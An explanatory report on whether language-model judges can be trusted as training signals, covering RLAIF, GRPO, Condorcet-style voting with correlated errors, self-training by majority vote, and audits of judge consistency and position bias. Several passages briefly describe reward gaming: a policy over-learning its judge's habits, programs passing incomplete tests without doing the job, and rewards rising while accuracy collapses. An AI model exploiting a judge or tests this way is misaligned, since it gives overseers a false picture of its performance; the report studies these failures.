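# Whether judgements made by language models can be trusted as training signals, and what consistency shows about them

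## How a model's judgements become training signals, and what reliability means

A large language model is a program that continues text by computing a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. Those probabilities depend on billions of numbers, called parameters, that are set during training. Developers first fit the parameters to a large amount of existing text, then adjust them so that the model follows instructions, reasons correctly and refuses harmful requests. For this second step, they need some measure of which outputs are good. The measure used to come mostly from people, who read two answers and marked the better one, but it increasingly comes from another language model or from the model being trained.

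A judge is a model that scores, ranks or labels an output or an action. A training signal is any label, preference or reward used to change a model's parameters. The model being trained is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) for a rule that gives each possible output or action a probability. The judge and the policy may be separate models or copies of the same one.

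The simplest judgement is a true/false label, which marks an answer as correct or incorrect. A score puts an answer on a scale. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, had a model rate texts from 1 to 10 and averaged the ten numbers, weighted by the probability the model gave each, so an even split between 7 and 8 counts as 7.5. A preference picks the better of two answers. For an agent that acts in steps, such as a household robot, the judgement may be a reward for one action, say 1 for a useful move, 0 for a neutral one and −1 for a bad one.

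### One preference, from prompt to parameter update

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic trained an assistant to be harmless without human labels for harm. Suppose a user asks for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi. The assistant writes two responses. Response A names an app for the job, and response B declines and explains why. The judge, also a language model, receives the conversation, both responses, and a written principle, for instance to choose what a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The prompt ends where the letter of the better response would come next. A script reads the probabilities the judge assigns to A and B and rescales them to add up to one.

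Suppose the judge's two probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8. This pair is a "soft" label because it preserves the judge's uncertainty, whereas a hard label would be 0 and 1. Bai and colleagues got much better results with soft labels than with hard ones. When they had the judge reason in writing before choosing, its probabilities were nearly always close to 0 or 1. Training improved when they restricted those probabilities to the range from 0.4 to 0.6.

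The label next trains a reward model, a network that gives any single response a number. Call the numbers s(A) and s(B). They imply a probability that B is better:

p = exp(s(B)) / (exp(s(A)) + exp(s(B)))

Training minimises the cross-entropy, −0.8 log p − 0.2 log(1 − p), which is smallest at p = 0.8, where s(B) exceeds s(A) by log 4, about 1.39. The label fixes only the gap between the two scores, so adding ten to both would leave p unchanged. A single comparison has a very small effect on training. Bai and colleagues used 182,831 comparisons made by a model for harmlessness and 135,296 made by people for helpfulness.

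Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy to earn high scores. Algorithms differ in the details. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey, set out a widely used one called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, each answer receives a reward, and the algorithm converts each reward into an advantage, which measures how much better the answer did than its group:

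advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Four answers with rewards 8, 6, 6 and 4 have a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of about 1.41, so their advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The update multiplies each advantage by the gradient of the answer's log-probability, which is the direction to move the parameters to make that answer more likely. This makes the best answer more likely and the worst less likely, while the two in the middle contribute nothing to the update. A cap on the size of each step and a penalty for diverging from a reference model limit how far the policy moves. The process then repeats with new prompts.

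This arithmetic is the same whether or not the judge's verdict is correct. If the judge had favoured the response with the app, training would have made that response more likely. The policy can also learn the judge's habits too well. After too much training, Bai and colleagues' assistant answered hostile prompts with stock reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

### From human labels to a model's own votes

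*Constitutional AI* named the practice reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), by analogy with the older reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), but did not settle whether a model's labels were as good as people's. Lee and colleagues tested this with Google's 2023 models. Human raters preferred summaries from the policy trained on AI labels to those from a baseline with neither kind of training 71% of the time, and preferred summaries from the policy trained on human labels to the baseline's 73% of the time. When raters compared the two policies directly, the result was a tie. In the harmless dialogue task, they rated 88% of the AI-trained policy's responses harmless, against 76% of the human-trained policy's.

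The judge in most of those experiments was a larger model than the policy. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) used one model as both judge and policy. Meta's Llama 2 70B wrote four answers to each prompt and scored them out of five. The best and worst answers formed a preference pair for direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on pairs without a separate reward model. After two rounds, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo had risen from 9.9% to 20.4%, though GPT-4 judged the comparisons, and mathematics and logical reasoning did not improve. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sampled many answers to a question, treated the most frequent one as correct, and rewarded every answer that matched it, without any explicit judging.

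Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls AI feedback a default method and describes its spread to rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a judge checks one by one for a given prompt. Cost explains much of its popularity. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while one from a leading model costs less than a cent. People also cannot read every long chain of reasoning that a model produces in training, and some work may be too hard for them to grade. Yuan and colleagues argued that superhuman agents will need superhuman feedback. Bai and colleagues more cautiously suggested that AI supervision might keep up with stronger systems if the supervisor stays aligned with human aims and its abilities grow in proportion.

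Training signals can also come from sources that don't depend on a model's opinion. A script can compare a mathematical answer with a reference answer or run a program against tests, and a proof checker can accept or reject a formal proof. Labels from such sources, or from the agreement of experts, are called gold labels. Where they exist, they are usually the safer choice, although incomplete tests can reward a program that passes without doing the job. But they are hard to supply because, as Yang and colleagues point out, every new task needs its own answer or test, and creative writing, open-ended questions and long interactions often allow several good outcomes. Developers therefore use model judges mostly on tasks where they have the fewest gold labels to check the judgements against.

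*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's work, describes replacing the human probability of preferring one answer with a model's probability. It then matters how closely the model's preferences match people's, and how its bias affects the policy trained on them.

### A scale that reads two kilos too high

Psychologists and statisticians have long distinguished between reliability, accuracy and validity. If a bathroom scale always reads two kilos too high, someone who weighs 70 kilos will see 72 every time they step on it. The scale is perfectly reliable because it gives the same reading when nothing relevant has changed, but it is inaccurate because no reading matches the true weight. Validity depends on what the reading is used for. The scale is a valid measure of weight gained since last month, because subtracting the earlier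 reading from the later one removes the two-kilo error. It would be a poor measure of body fat even if the error were fixed.

For a judge, accuracy is the share of verdicts that match gold labels. Reliability is how consistently the judge gives the same verdict when nothing relevant has changed. It is called test-retest reliability when the judge is tested on the identical input again. Validity is how well a verdict measures what it is meant to measure, such as the correctness of an answer rather than its length or confident tone. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) links reliability to random error, which makes verdicts vary from one run to the next, and validity to systematic error, which shifts them in the same direction each time. The paper criticises research on judges because most of it had tested reliability.

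Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024), in *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, distinguish reliability from calibration. A judge that is right nine times in ten when it reports 90% confidence is well calibrated, but it may still return different verdicts on the same answer. They also warn against relying on the consistency that developers get by switching off the randomness in a model's output. The judge then repeats a single draw exactly, which shows nothing about how much other draws would have differed.

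*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) models how scores change when developers replace a judge with a newer version, which helps show how much harm a constant error does in training. If every score moves by the same amount, the answers keep their order and a simple conversion recovers the old scores. If the order changes, no conversion can restore it, because two answers with the same old score may now have different new ones. If the scores bunch up on one value, little information is left to convert.

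In GRPO, adding two points to each of the rewards 8, 6, 6 and 4 leaves the advantages, and therefore the update, unchanged. Swapping the scores of the best and worst answers makes the update favour the worst answer as strongly as it should have favoured the best. If all four answers get a 6, every reward equals the mean and the policy has nothing to learn from. A scale that always reads two kilos too heavy is therefore a fairly mild case for training that compares answers with one another, though the same error matters more where a cut-off turns scores into true/false labels. A judge is more worrying when its error affects only some answers, like a scale that adds two kilos only to people in red shirts, because it can be perfectly consistent and still rank answers wrongly.

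There is some reason to expect models to make errors of that type. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is "high-noise and low-bias" while synthetic preference data is "low-noise and high-bias". This is a practitioner's summary rather than a measurement, but if it holds, model judges will tend to look best on tests of noise, such as repeating a question.

### Where is the flowerpot?

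*LLM-Based Offline Learning for Embodied Agents via Consistency-Guided Reward Ensemble* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways to look for consistency besides repetition, and uses a household example. An agent's instruction is to water the plants. A judge must score the actions in recordings of earlier attempts, including "go to the living room" and "go to the balcony". The flowerpot is in the living room, but the judge isn't given that information, and common sense suggests it could be in either place.

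A model is contextually consistent if it gives the same verdict when the prompt, wording or examples change. Lee and colleagues ask the same question using several prompts, which differ in their explanations, worked examples and whether they ask for step-by-step reasoning. They then keep the most frequent reward. If a preference for the living room disappears when the wording changes, it probably depended more on the wording than on the home.

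Structural consistency means that verdicts fit the facts of the situation, such as objects, places and relations, and also fit one another logically. A judge that ranks the living room above the balcony, the balcony above the kitchen and the kitchen above the living room has made a mistake, and this is clear without knowing where the pot is. Lee and colleagues test the fit with the facts by asking, under each prompt, a question with a known answer, such as which visible objects matter for the instruction. They discard the reward from any prompt that produces a wrong answer.

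Temporal consistency means that the model's judgements of single steps fit its judgement of the whole sequence. To check this, the procedure gathers the highest-scoring actions and has the model judge whether together they would get the plants watered. Walking to the balcony, picking up a book and sitting down might each look reasonable for a moment, but together they don't water anything. If the answer is no, the procedure excludes the rewards for those actions from the vote. Training experiments would have to test whether agents learn better from rewards filtered in these ways.

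All these checks are attractive because nobody has to know the correct reward. The factual questions need answers, but finding out what is in the room is much easier than getting a gold label for every action. Calling a judge a second or a tenth time costs almost nothing, while gold labels for many judgements are scarce or disputed. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty give the example of tumour diagnosis, where experts can disagree.

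But a judge can be consistently wrong. Suppose the judge's training text places potted plants on balconies more often than in living rooms. The judge may then favour the balcony whichever prompt it is given. The vote is unanimous, the plan of walking to the balcony, finding the pot and watering it is coherent, and running the judge again the next day gives the same result. But none of the prompts includes the pot's location, so asking again does not supply it. Yang and colleagues warn that rewards based on agreement can reinforce mistakes that a model's outputs share.

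A judge can also stay consistent when its scores should change. For example, two prompts might be identical except that a flowerpot is in the living room in one and on the balcony in the other. The scores for the two locations should swap between prompts. A judge that scores the balcony higher both times would pass a test of stability even though its scores don't reflect where the pot is.

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) turns this into two probabilities. Invariance is the chance that a verdict stays the same after an edit that should not affect it. Sensitivity is the chance that it changes after an edit that should. A judge that always gives the same verdict scores 1 on invariance and 0 on sensitivity, and the paper proves that neither score limits the other. In its experiments, seven judges assessed whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence.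 Human annotators decided which edits should matter, such as rewriting "may improve performance in this basin" to cover all basins. With the judges' cut-offs set for high invariance, verdicts stayed the same after 94.5% of the irrelevant edits and changed after only 31.9% of the relevant ones. Sensitivity counts any change of verdict, so some of those changes may have gone in the wrong direction.

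## When agreement should track accuracy: the theory

A judge that gives the same answer under every prompt can still be wrong. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out conditions under which agreement does go with accuracy. Suppose people vote on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Each voter has the same probability p of being right, p is above one half, and whether one voter is right does not affect the chance that another is. Then, by Condorcet's jury theorem, a larger jury (of odd size, to avoid ties) is more likely to reach a correct majority, and the probability approaches 1 as the jury grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the votes to tosses of a coin biased towards the truth. With enough votes, the share that are correct settles near p, which is more than half.

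Majority voting amplifies whichever answer the voters already lean towards. Eleven voters who are each right 70% of the time produce a correct majority about 92% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 25% of the time, and adding voters lowers that figure further.

The margin of a vote also indicates how likely the majority is to be right. If independent voters are each right with probability p and the majority wins by d votes, the majority is right with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^d), a formula that appears in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026). At p = 0.7, a 6–5 majority is right 70% of the time, the same as a single voter, while an 11–0 majority is right 99.99% of the time. Anyone who treats a unanimous verdict as a safe training label is relying on something like this calculation.

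### Votes with a common cause

The weak point is the assumption that votes are independent. Jurors who vote in secret can't influence one another, but they may all have heard the same lying witness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against confusing independence with a lack of influence between voters, because a common cause makes votes correlated even when no vote affects another. Language models' judgements have many common causes, including overlapping training text and similar training methods. Repeated samples from one model differ only in the random draw.

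Let r be the correlation between two voters' correctness, which is 0 for independent voters and 1 for voters who are always right or wrong together. Then n votes carry roughly the information of

n / (1 + (n − 1) r)

independent ones. Eleven votes at r = 0.3 are worth 2.75. Adding voters hardly helps, because the formula never exceeds 1/r, here about 3.3. *Odds Law* (2026) derives it by asking how many independent votes would make the share of correct votes vary as much as it does. An approximation in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) converts the effective number into accuracy, and 2.75 votes at 70% each give about 77%, well short of 92%.

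Measured correlations are often at least this high. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven developers decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their answers on 1,000 pairs were scored against the majority view of 100 people per pair. The average correlation between judges' errors was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. The panel reached 72.0% accuracy by voting, and its best single member reached 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94% by voting. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Some of those verdicts may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences, since Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed. But the difficulty of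 the pairs, measured by that disagreement, explained only 7% of the panel's shortfall, or 13.5% with a finer measure.

Three trading signals in *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) were even more like a single vote. Their correlation was 0.96, and their majority was right 59.9% of the time, compared with the 64.9% expected if they were independent. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) fits a model of shared errors to the votes of 28 language models on four tasks. The model is meant to help choose how many votes an answer should need when accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one are not equally bad.

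### Where the majority stalls

The effective number of votes is a useful summary, but it doesn't determine how often the majority is right. *Unanimously Bullish* points out that even with three voters, the majority's accuracy depends on how often all three are right together, which the correlations between pairs don't determine.

A judge may face two kinds of item. On 80% of items, each vote is right with probability 0.85. On the other 20%, something misleads the judge, and each vote is right with probability 0.10. Within each kind, the votes are independent. A single vote is right 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 70% of the time, as in the first example, but the majority of eleven is right 79.8% of the time instead of 92%. The majority is right on nearly every item of the first kind and wrong on nearly every item of the second, so even a thousand votes would do no better than 80%.

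The correlation in this mixture is 0.43, so eleven votes are equivalent to about 2.1 independent ones, and the approximation above predicts an accuracy of 74%. The mixture's actual accuracy is higher because its errors are concentrated on a minority of items. *Odds Law* shows that, in general, as votes accumulate, the majority's error rate approaches the share of items on which a single vote is more likely to be wrong than right. If common causes make some items harder but never push p below one half, the majority still converges on the correct answer, but more slowly.

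The errors that remain are also almost unanimous. On the misleading items, at least nine of the eleven votes go to the wrong answer 91% of the time. This affects how to interpret a margin, as the following calculation shows for two judges whose single votes are each right 70% of the time.

| Vote | Majority right, independent votes | Majority right, mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 6–5 | 70% | 82% |
| 7–4 | 93% | 93% |
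| 8–3 | 98.6% | 90% |
| 9–2 | 99.7% | 84% |
| 10–1 | 99.95% | 77% |
| 11–0 | 99.99% | 68% |

In the mixture, a unanimous verdict is less trustworthy than a single vote. This is because, with these numbers, the judge is more likely to give the wrong answer on bad items than the right answer on good ones. If the 0.85 were 0.95, unanimous verdicts would be right 88% of the time. Kohli found a similar rate when all nine judges agreed. Their label was correct 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected if their errors were independent.

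Treating the two kinds of item separately restores only one of the theorem's premises. Votes are independent within each kind, but the premise that each voter is right more often than not fails on the misleading items, where voting removes random errors but leaves the bias voters share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a general tension in which holding more common causes fixed, to make votes independent, makes it more likely that voters are usually wrong in some of those fixed circumstances.

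### When the votes train the voter

So far a vote has only chosen a label. In the TTRL method of Zuo and colleagues, the label also trains the model that cast the votes. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, analyse the result for a single question. They start from a standard objective in reinforcement learning:

maximise E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

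Here y is an answer drawn from the policy π, and r(y) is 1 if the answer matches the majority and 0 otherwise. E is the average over such answers. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π has moved from a reference policy π_ref. It is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over answers drawn from π. The number β sets how heavily this divergence is penalized.

The best policy has a simple form. Define

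π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this for r(y) and substituting it into the objective turns the objective into β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on π. The second is never positive and reaches zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the optimum.

Since the reward is either 1 or 0, the optimum multiplies the probability of the majority answer by e^(1/β) and every other probability by 1, then divides them all by Z. Taking the ratio of the two groups removes Z:

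new odds of the majority answer = e^(1/β) × old odds

With β = 1, each round multiplies an answer's odds by about 2.72. An answer that makes up 0.40 of the samples has odds of 0.67. One round raises the odds to 1.81, a share of 0.64, and two more rounds raise the share to 0.83 and then 0.93. This process, called sharpening, concentrates the samples on the answer the model already gave most often. The calculation doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct, so a wrong answer that starts at 0.40 rises just as fast.

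The climb past 0.64 also depends on the choice of reference. He et al. reset it to the current policy in each round, so the penalty for moving never accumulates. If the reference remained the starting model, the optimum would be 0.64 in every round and the share would stop there.

### Does the convergence theorem hold?

He and colleagues derive from this update that if the same answer wins every vote and its share rises in every round, the share converges to 1, and its distance from 1 shrinks by a factor of e^(−1/β) per round. In the limit, the model always gives the original majority answer but still reaches it by different lines of reasoning, in the same proportions as before training.

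The predicted limit is more reliable than the predicted rate. The gap shrinks by a factor of e^(−1/β) per round only if each round reaches its optimum, as noted in the proof, while real training takes one partial step before voting again. If each step covers a fraction η of the distance to the optimum, then near the limit each round multiplies the gap by 1 − η(1 − e^(−1/β)). With β = 1 and full steps (η = 1), this factor is 0.37, and cutting the gap to a tenth takes between two and three rounds. With η = 0.1, it is 0.94, and the same reduction takes about 35 rounds.

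The assumption that the share always rises is also too weak. A share that starts at 0.4 and gains 0.1, then 0.05, then 0.025, and so on, halving each time, always rises but never passes 0.6. The appendix uses a stronger assumption, that η never falls below some positive minimum, which is sufficient. But two inequalities in the proof point the wrong way, because they apply the shrinkage factor from the end of training to every round. In the example with full steps, they would require the gap to fall from 0.60 to 0.22 or less in the first round, but it falls only to 0.36. This is easy to fix, because a step of given efficiency closes a larger proportion of the gap as the share rises, so the slow progress at the start provides a valid bound for all later rounds. The share still converges to 1 at a geometric rate, but a slower one than the theorem gives.

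The assumption that the same answer wins every vote matters more in practice. It is safe when very many answers are sampled per question. He and colleagues checked it with 1,024 samples per round and found that the majority answer never changed, but their ordinary training used only eight. If a model prefers one of two answers by 55 to 45, the less likely answer wins about 39% of votes with eight samples (with ties settled by a coin toss) and less than 0.1% with 1,024. With few samples, training can therefore reinforce either of two similarly likely answers by chance.

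The predicted sharpening occurred where the assumption held. He et al. trained a model on four mathematics problems, one at a time, and within 50 steps the leading answer's share of the samples rose from 7–15% to 98.5–99.8%. Training on many questions at once is harder to predict because they all change the same parameters, and the reward can keep rising while accuracy collapses.

### What a second model changes

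Yang, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Co-RL*, follow the correct answer instead of the majority answer. Let p be the probability that the model answers a question correctly, and lump all wrong answers together as one. The model draws an odd number K of samples, of which C are correct, and GRPO rewards those that agree with the majority. On average p then changes at the rate

dp/dt = η p(1 − p) · E[ sign(C − K/2) · √(C(K − C)) / K ]

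where η is now the learning rate. The sign is +1 when the correct answer wins the vote and −1 when it loses. The square-root term is the standard deviation of the rewards, which is zero when all samples agree. A 7–4 win and a 7–4 loss push equally hard in opposite directions, so the more likely of the two decides the average. If p starts above one half it rises to 1, and if it starts below one half it falls to 0. At exactly one half the pushes cancel, but any small deviation grows, like the lean of a pencil balanced on its tip.

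In the mixture, these dynamics raise the probability of a correct answer from 0.85 to 1 on the easier items and lower it from 0.10 to 0 on the harder ones. The accuracy of a single answer rises from 70% to 80%, but these dynamics can raise it no further. The model is now always wrong on the harder items, where it used to be right one time in ten.

In Co-RL two models answer the same question, and each receives its reward for matching the other's majority. Model A's probability moves at the rate

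dp_A/dt = q(p_A) · (2V(p_B) − 1)

where q is always positive and V(p_B) is the chance that model B's vote is correct. The direction in which A moves therefore depends entirely on B, and the reverse holds for B. If one starts above one half and the other below, they move towards each other, and the first to cross the halfway line joins the other's side. Yang, Bian and colleagues prove that, with equal learning rates, both end at the correct answer if p_A + p_B is greater than 1 and both end at the wrong one if it is less than 1.

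In the paper's example, one model is at 0.9 and the other at 0.2 on half of the questions, and the roles are reversed on the rest. Each model would end up right on half of the questions if it trained alone, but when they train together, both end up right on all of them because their values sum to 1.1 on every question.

Under the same theorem, two models can also do worse together than alone. If the numbers are 0.8 and 0.1 instead, each model alone would still end up right on half of the questions, but together both end up wrong on all of them because the sum is only 0.9. A good model can lose what it would have learned alone when its partner is more confident in the wrong answer than it is in the right one. Two identical models gain nothing, since p + p exceeds 1 only when p exceeds one half.

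In the mixture, the judge is right with probability 0.85 on ordinary items and 0.10 on misleading ones. If it is paired with a second model that has the same two probabilities but its own, independently placed misleading items, 32% of items are misleading for only one model. On these, the models' probabilities of being right sum to 0.95, which is below 1, so training leads both to the wrong answer. Their final accuracy is 64%, against 80% for either alone. If the 0.10 were 0.20, the sum would be 1.05 and the final accuracy 96%. A second model that makes different mistakes therefore helps only if, on the items that mislead only the first, it is more likely to be right than the first is to be wrong.

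Yang, Bian and colleagues compared pairs of models on 500 mathematics problems before any of this training. In pairs from different families (models with separate architectures and training data), exactly one model was right on 29% to 33% of problems. The figure was 19% to 25% for pairs from the same family and for a model paired with a second sample of itself. Random sampling alone could therefore account for most of the disagreement between different families, though every different-family pair tested had a higher figure than any other pair.

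The tipping point is one half because the analysis treats all wrong answers as one. On a problem with many possible wrong answers, a correct answer with a share of 0.3 still usually wins the vote if no wrong answer has more than 0.1. The analysis also leaves out the penalty for moving away from a reference policy and the cap on step size. It is best read as a guide to the direction of training on a question with one common wrong answer.

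### Coherence as a regulariser

Voting treats each question separately. Another approach is to choose answers that fit together across many questions. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) defines the coherence of a set of answers as the base-2 logarithm of the probability a model gives to the whole set. That probability is the product of the first answer's probability, the second's given the first, the third's given both, and so on.

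The most coherent set of answers does not always contain the most popular answer to each question. In an example from the paper, a model expects people to put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries with probability 0.30. It gives probability 0.175 to mustard on burgers with ketchup on fries, and the same to each of three other combinations without mayonnaise. Mustard is more popular than mayonnaise on burgers (0.35 against 0.30), and ketchup is more popular than mayonnaise on fries by the same margin. But mayonnaise on both is the most probable pair, with a coherence of −1.74 against −2.51 for each of the others.

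With the sign reversed, coherence is the number of bits needed to write the answers down in a code built from the model's probabilities. This links it to an old idea in statistics. A flexible learner can fit its labelled examples perfectly and still fail on new ones, and a regulariser counters this by penalising complicated solutions. Qiu and colleagues prove that, with probability 1 − δ, accuracy on N randomly chosen labelled examples differs from accuracy on all questions by at most

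√( (2L + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N )

where L is the length of the answer set in bits. With 1,000 labelled examples and δ = 0.05, a set that takes 20 bits has a gap of at most 15 percentage points. For a set that takes 500 bits the limit is 71 points, which is nearly useless.

The number of bits depends on the model used to measure them, so a model has to be chosen. Qiu and colleagues show that, among regularisers of this type, a lower bound on worst-case accuracy is highest when the model's probabilities are closest to the process that generates the correct answers. They argue that a pretrained language model is the best available approximation to that process. They note that a method with the best guaranteed minimum can still do worse than another on typical problems, and they did not directly compare their method with other regularisers. The bounds also assume some labelled examples. They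 conjecture, based on a heuristic argument, that maximising coherence alone, without labels, amounts to the same thing.

The remaining premise is that the pretrained model is already close to the truth. On a misleading item from the mixture, the wrong answer has probability 0.90 and the right one 0.10, so the right answer takes 3.2 more bits to encode. If the questions are unrelated, the most coherent set takes the most probable answer to each, as a very large vote would, and is wrong on the same 20% of items. Coherence can correct such an item only if the answers to related questions shift the odds more than ninefold towards the truth. If those answers share the same bias, they may shift the odds the other way.

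Qiu and colleagues consider the objection that a conspiracy theory can be coherent too. They reply that most coherent falsehoods contradict the model's training text and so score poorly, but they leave open whether this is enough to single out the right set of answers. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) give a reason to doubt that it is. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting text, and a simpler but inaccurate picture of the world might predict text better than an accurate one. They think fine-tuning can make truth part of the target, for instance when human raters reward truthful answers, but this again requires people to supply labels.

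## Audits of how stable model judges are

An audit tests a judge on the same items several times, without training any model. The auditor can repeat a call exactly, swap the order of two answers, reword the instructions, look for circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A), or replace the judge with another version. These checks reveal noise, order effects and drift. The auditor would need gold labels to check whether the verdicts are right, and a training run to find out whether a policy improves by learning from those verdicts.

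### Repeating and reversing 21 judges

For *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 judgements from 21 judges on three benchmarks in March and April 2026. MT-Bench has 2,391 comparisons of chatbot answers, which experts marked as a win for one answer or a tie. JudgeBench has 350 harder pairs in subjects such as mathematics and coding, labelled for correctness rather than taste. RewardBench has 2,981 pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. The judges ran at temperature 0, which switches off random sampling.

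For most of the judges, Norman and colleagues repeated each MT-Bench and JudgeBench item three to five times in both orders. Test-retest reliability is corrected for chance and has a maximum of 1. The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the judge changes its verdict when the answers swap places. Position bias is how far the first position's share of wins is from one half. The table shows six of the judges, and its last column gives their agreement with the correct labels, using a measure explained below.

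| Judge | Test-retest, MT-Bench | Position bias, MT-Bench | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench | Kappa, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.192 | 0.189 | 0.367 | 0.289 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 0.125 | 0.122 | 0.219 | 0.578 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 0.038 | 0.035 | 0.020 | 0.841 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.959 | 0.047 | 0.127 | 0.380 | 0.325 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 0.004 | 0.038 | 0.022 | 0.875 |
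| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.888 | 0.020 | 0.181 | 0.156 | 0.715 |

Qwen 3 8B almost always gives the same verdict when a prompt is repeated, but it changes its verdict on 19% of MT-Bench pairs and 37% of JudgeBench pairs when the answers are swapped. These results are compatible because a judge that always picked the first answer would also give the same verdict on a repeated prompt. The Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Reliability* uses position bias as its example of a systematic error that reliability analysis does not detect.

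MiniMax M2.7 has nearly the same flip rate on MT-Bench but hardly any position bias, so its flips must go in both directions. It is also the least repeatable judge in the group, so some of those verdicts would probably have changed even if the answers had stayed in the same order. A flip rate therefore has to be compared with how often verdicts change when the same comparison is repeated, before the flips can be attributed to answer order.

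The size of Qwen's position bias is less certain than its existence. If a judge has to pick a winner and picks the same answer in both orders, each position gets one win. Only pairs whose verdict flips can move the first position's share of wins away from one half, and a flip rate of 0.189 can move it by at most 0.095. The reported bias of 0.192 is about twice that. The calculation may have subtracted the second position's share of wins from the first's, or counted ties as losses for the first position, but the stated definition mentions neither.

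Most judges were more sensitive to order on harder items. The median flip rate rose from 0.09 on MT-Bench to 0.17 on JudgeBench, although Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped less often on the harder set. A developer can cancel a constant position bias by asking the judge in both orders and averaging the results, but a flipped pair then becomes a tie and provides no preference to train on.

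### Kappa and the missing ties

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters after allowing for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a judge and a person each mark half of a set of answers as correct. If they marked the answers at random, they would agree 50% of the time. If they actually agree 85% of the time, their agreement is 35 percentage points above chance, out of a possible 50, so kappa is 0.70.

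On MT-Bench, the 21 judges matched the human preference on 79% to 85% of pairs, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. The correction for chance is too small to explain this gap, although Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to it and call it "kappa deflation". With three equally common labels (A, B and tie), chance agreement is one third, so 85% agreement should give a kappa of 0.775, which is a gap of 7.5 points. The paper reports a kappa of 0.48 for 85% agreement, and its gaps range from 34 to 41 points.

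Ties could explain the rest. The raw agreement figure leaves out every pair that people called a tie, whereas kappa seems to include them. If chance agreement is one third, a kappa of 0.48 corresponds to 65% agreement across all three labels. If people called a third of the pairs ties, a judge that got 85% of the other pairs right would reach 65% overall by recognising only about a quarter of the ties.

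RewardBench, which has no human ties, fits this explanation. If its two labels are equally common, correcting for chance should produce an average gap of 8.8 points, and the paper reports 10.2. Norman and colleagues plan to release the item-level verdicts, which could show whether ties are the cause. If they are, the judges are fairly good at choosing the better answer but often name a winner where people see a tie. In training, each of those verdicts would become a preference label for a difference that people don't care about.

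Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, took 102 good answers from RewardBench 2 and paired each one with an exact copy, which a judge should call a tie, and separately with a worse answer of similar length. Qwen2.5-32B and the newer Qwen3.6-35B called every identical pair a tie under both a neutral and a strict instruction. In the other pairs, they picked the better answer 82% and 87% of the time, respectively, with the neutral instruction, but 59% and 79% with the strict one. The results for identical and unequal pairs need to be reported together, like invariance and sensitivity.

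### How many repeats settle a verdict

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini from 2024 and GPT-4.1-mini from 2025, to compare two good answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts on a question differed from its majority verdict. Verdicts on about half the questions were nearly stable, with an average of 2.9% differing from the majority, compared with 23.6% for the rest.

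A single call matched the majority of 50 calls 86.6% of the time. Using three calls raised this to about 90%, and using 11 raised it to 95%. On the less stable half of the questions, reaching 90% took 15 calls, and even 50 were too few for 95%. Voting needs many calls when a judge is nearly undecided, as in the earlier 55-to-45 example.

The judges also picked winners between answers they had rated almost equally. When they scored the answers separately on a ten-point scale, the two answers' average scores differed by only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other.

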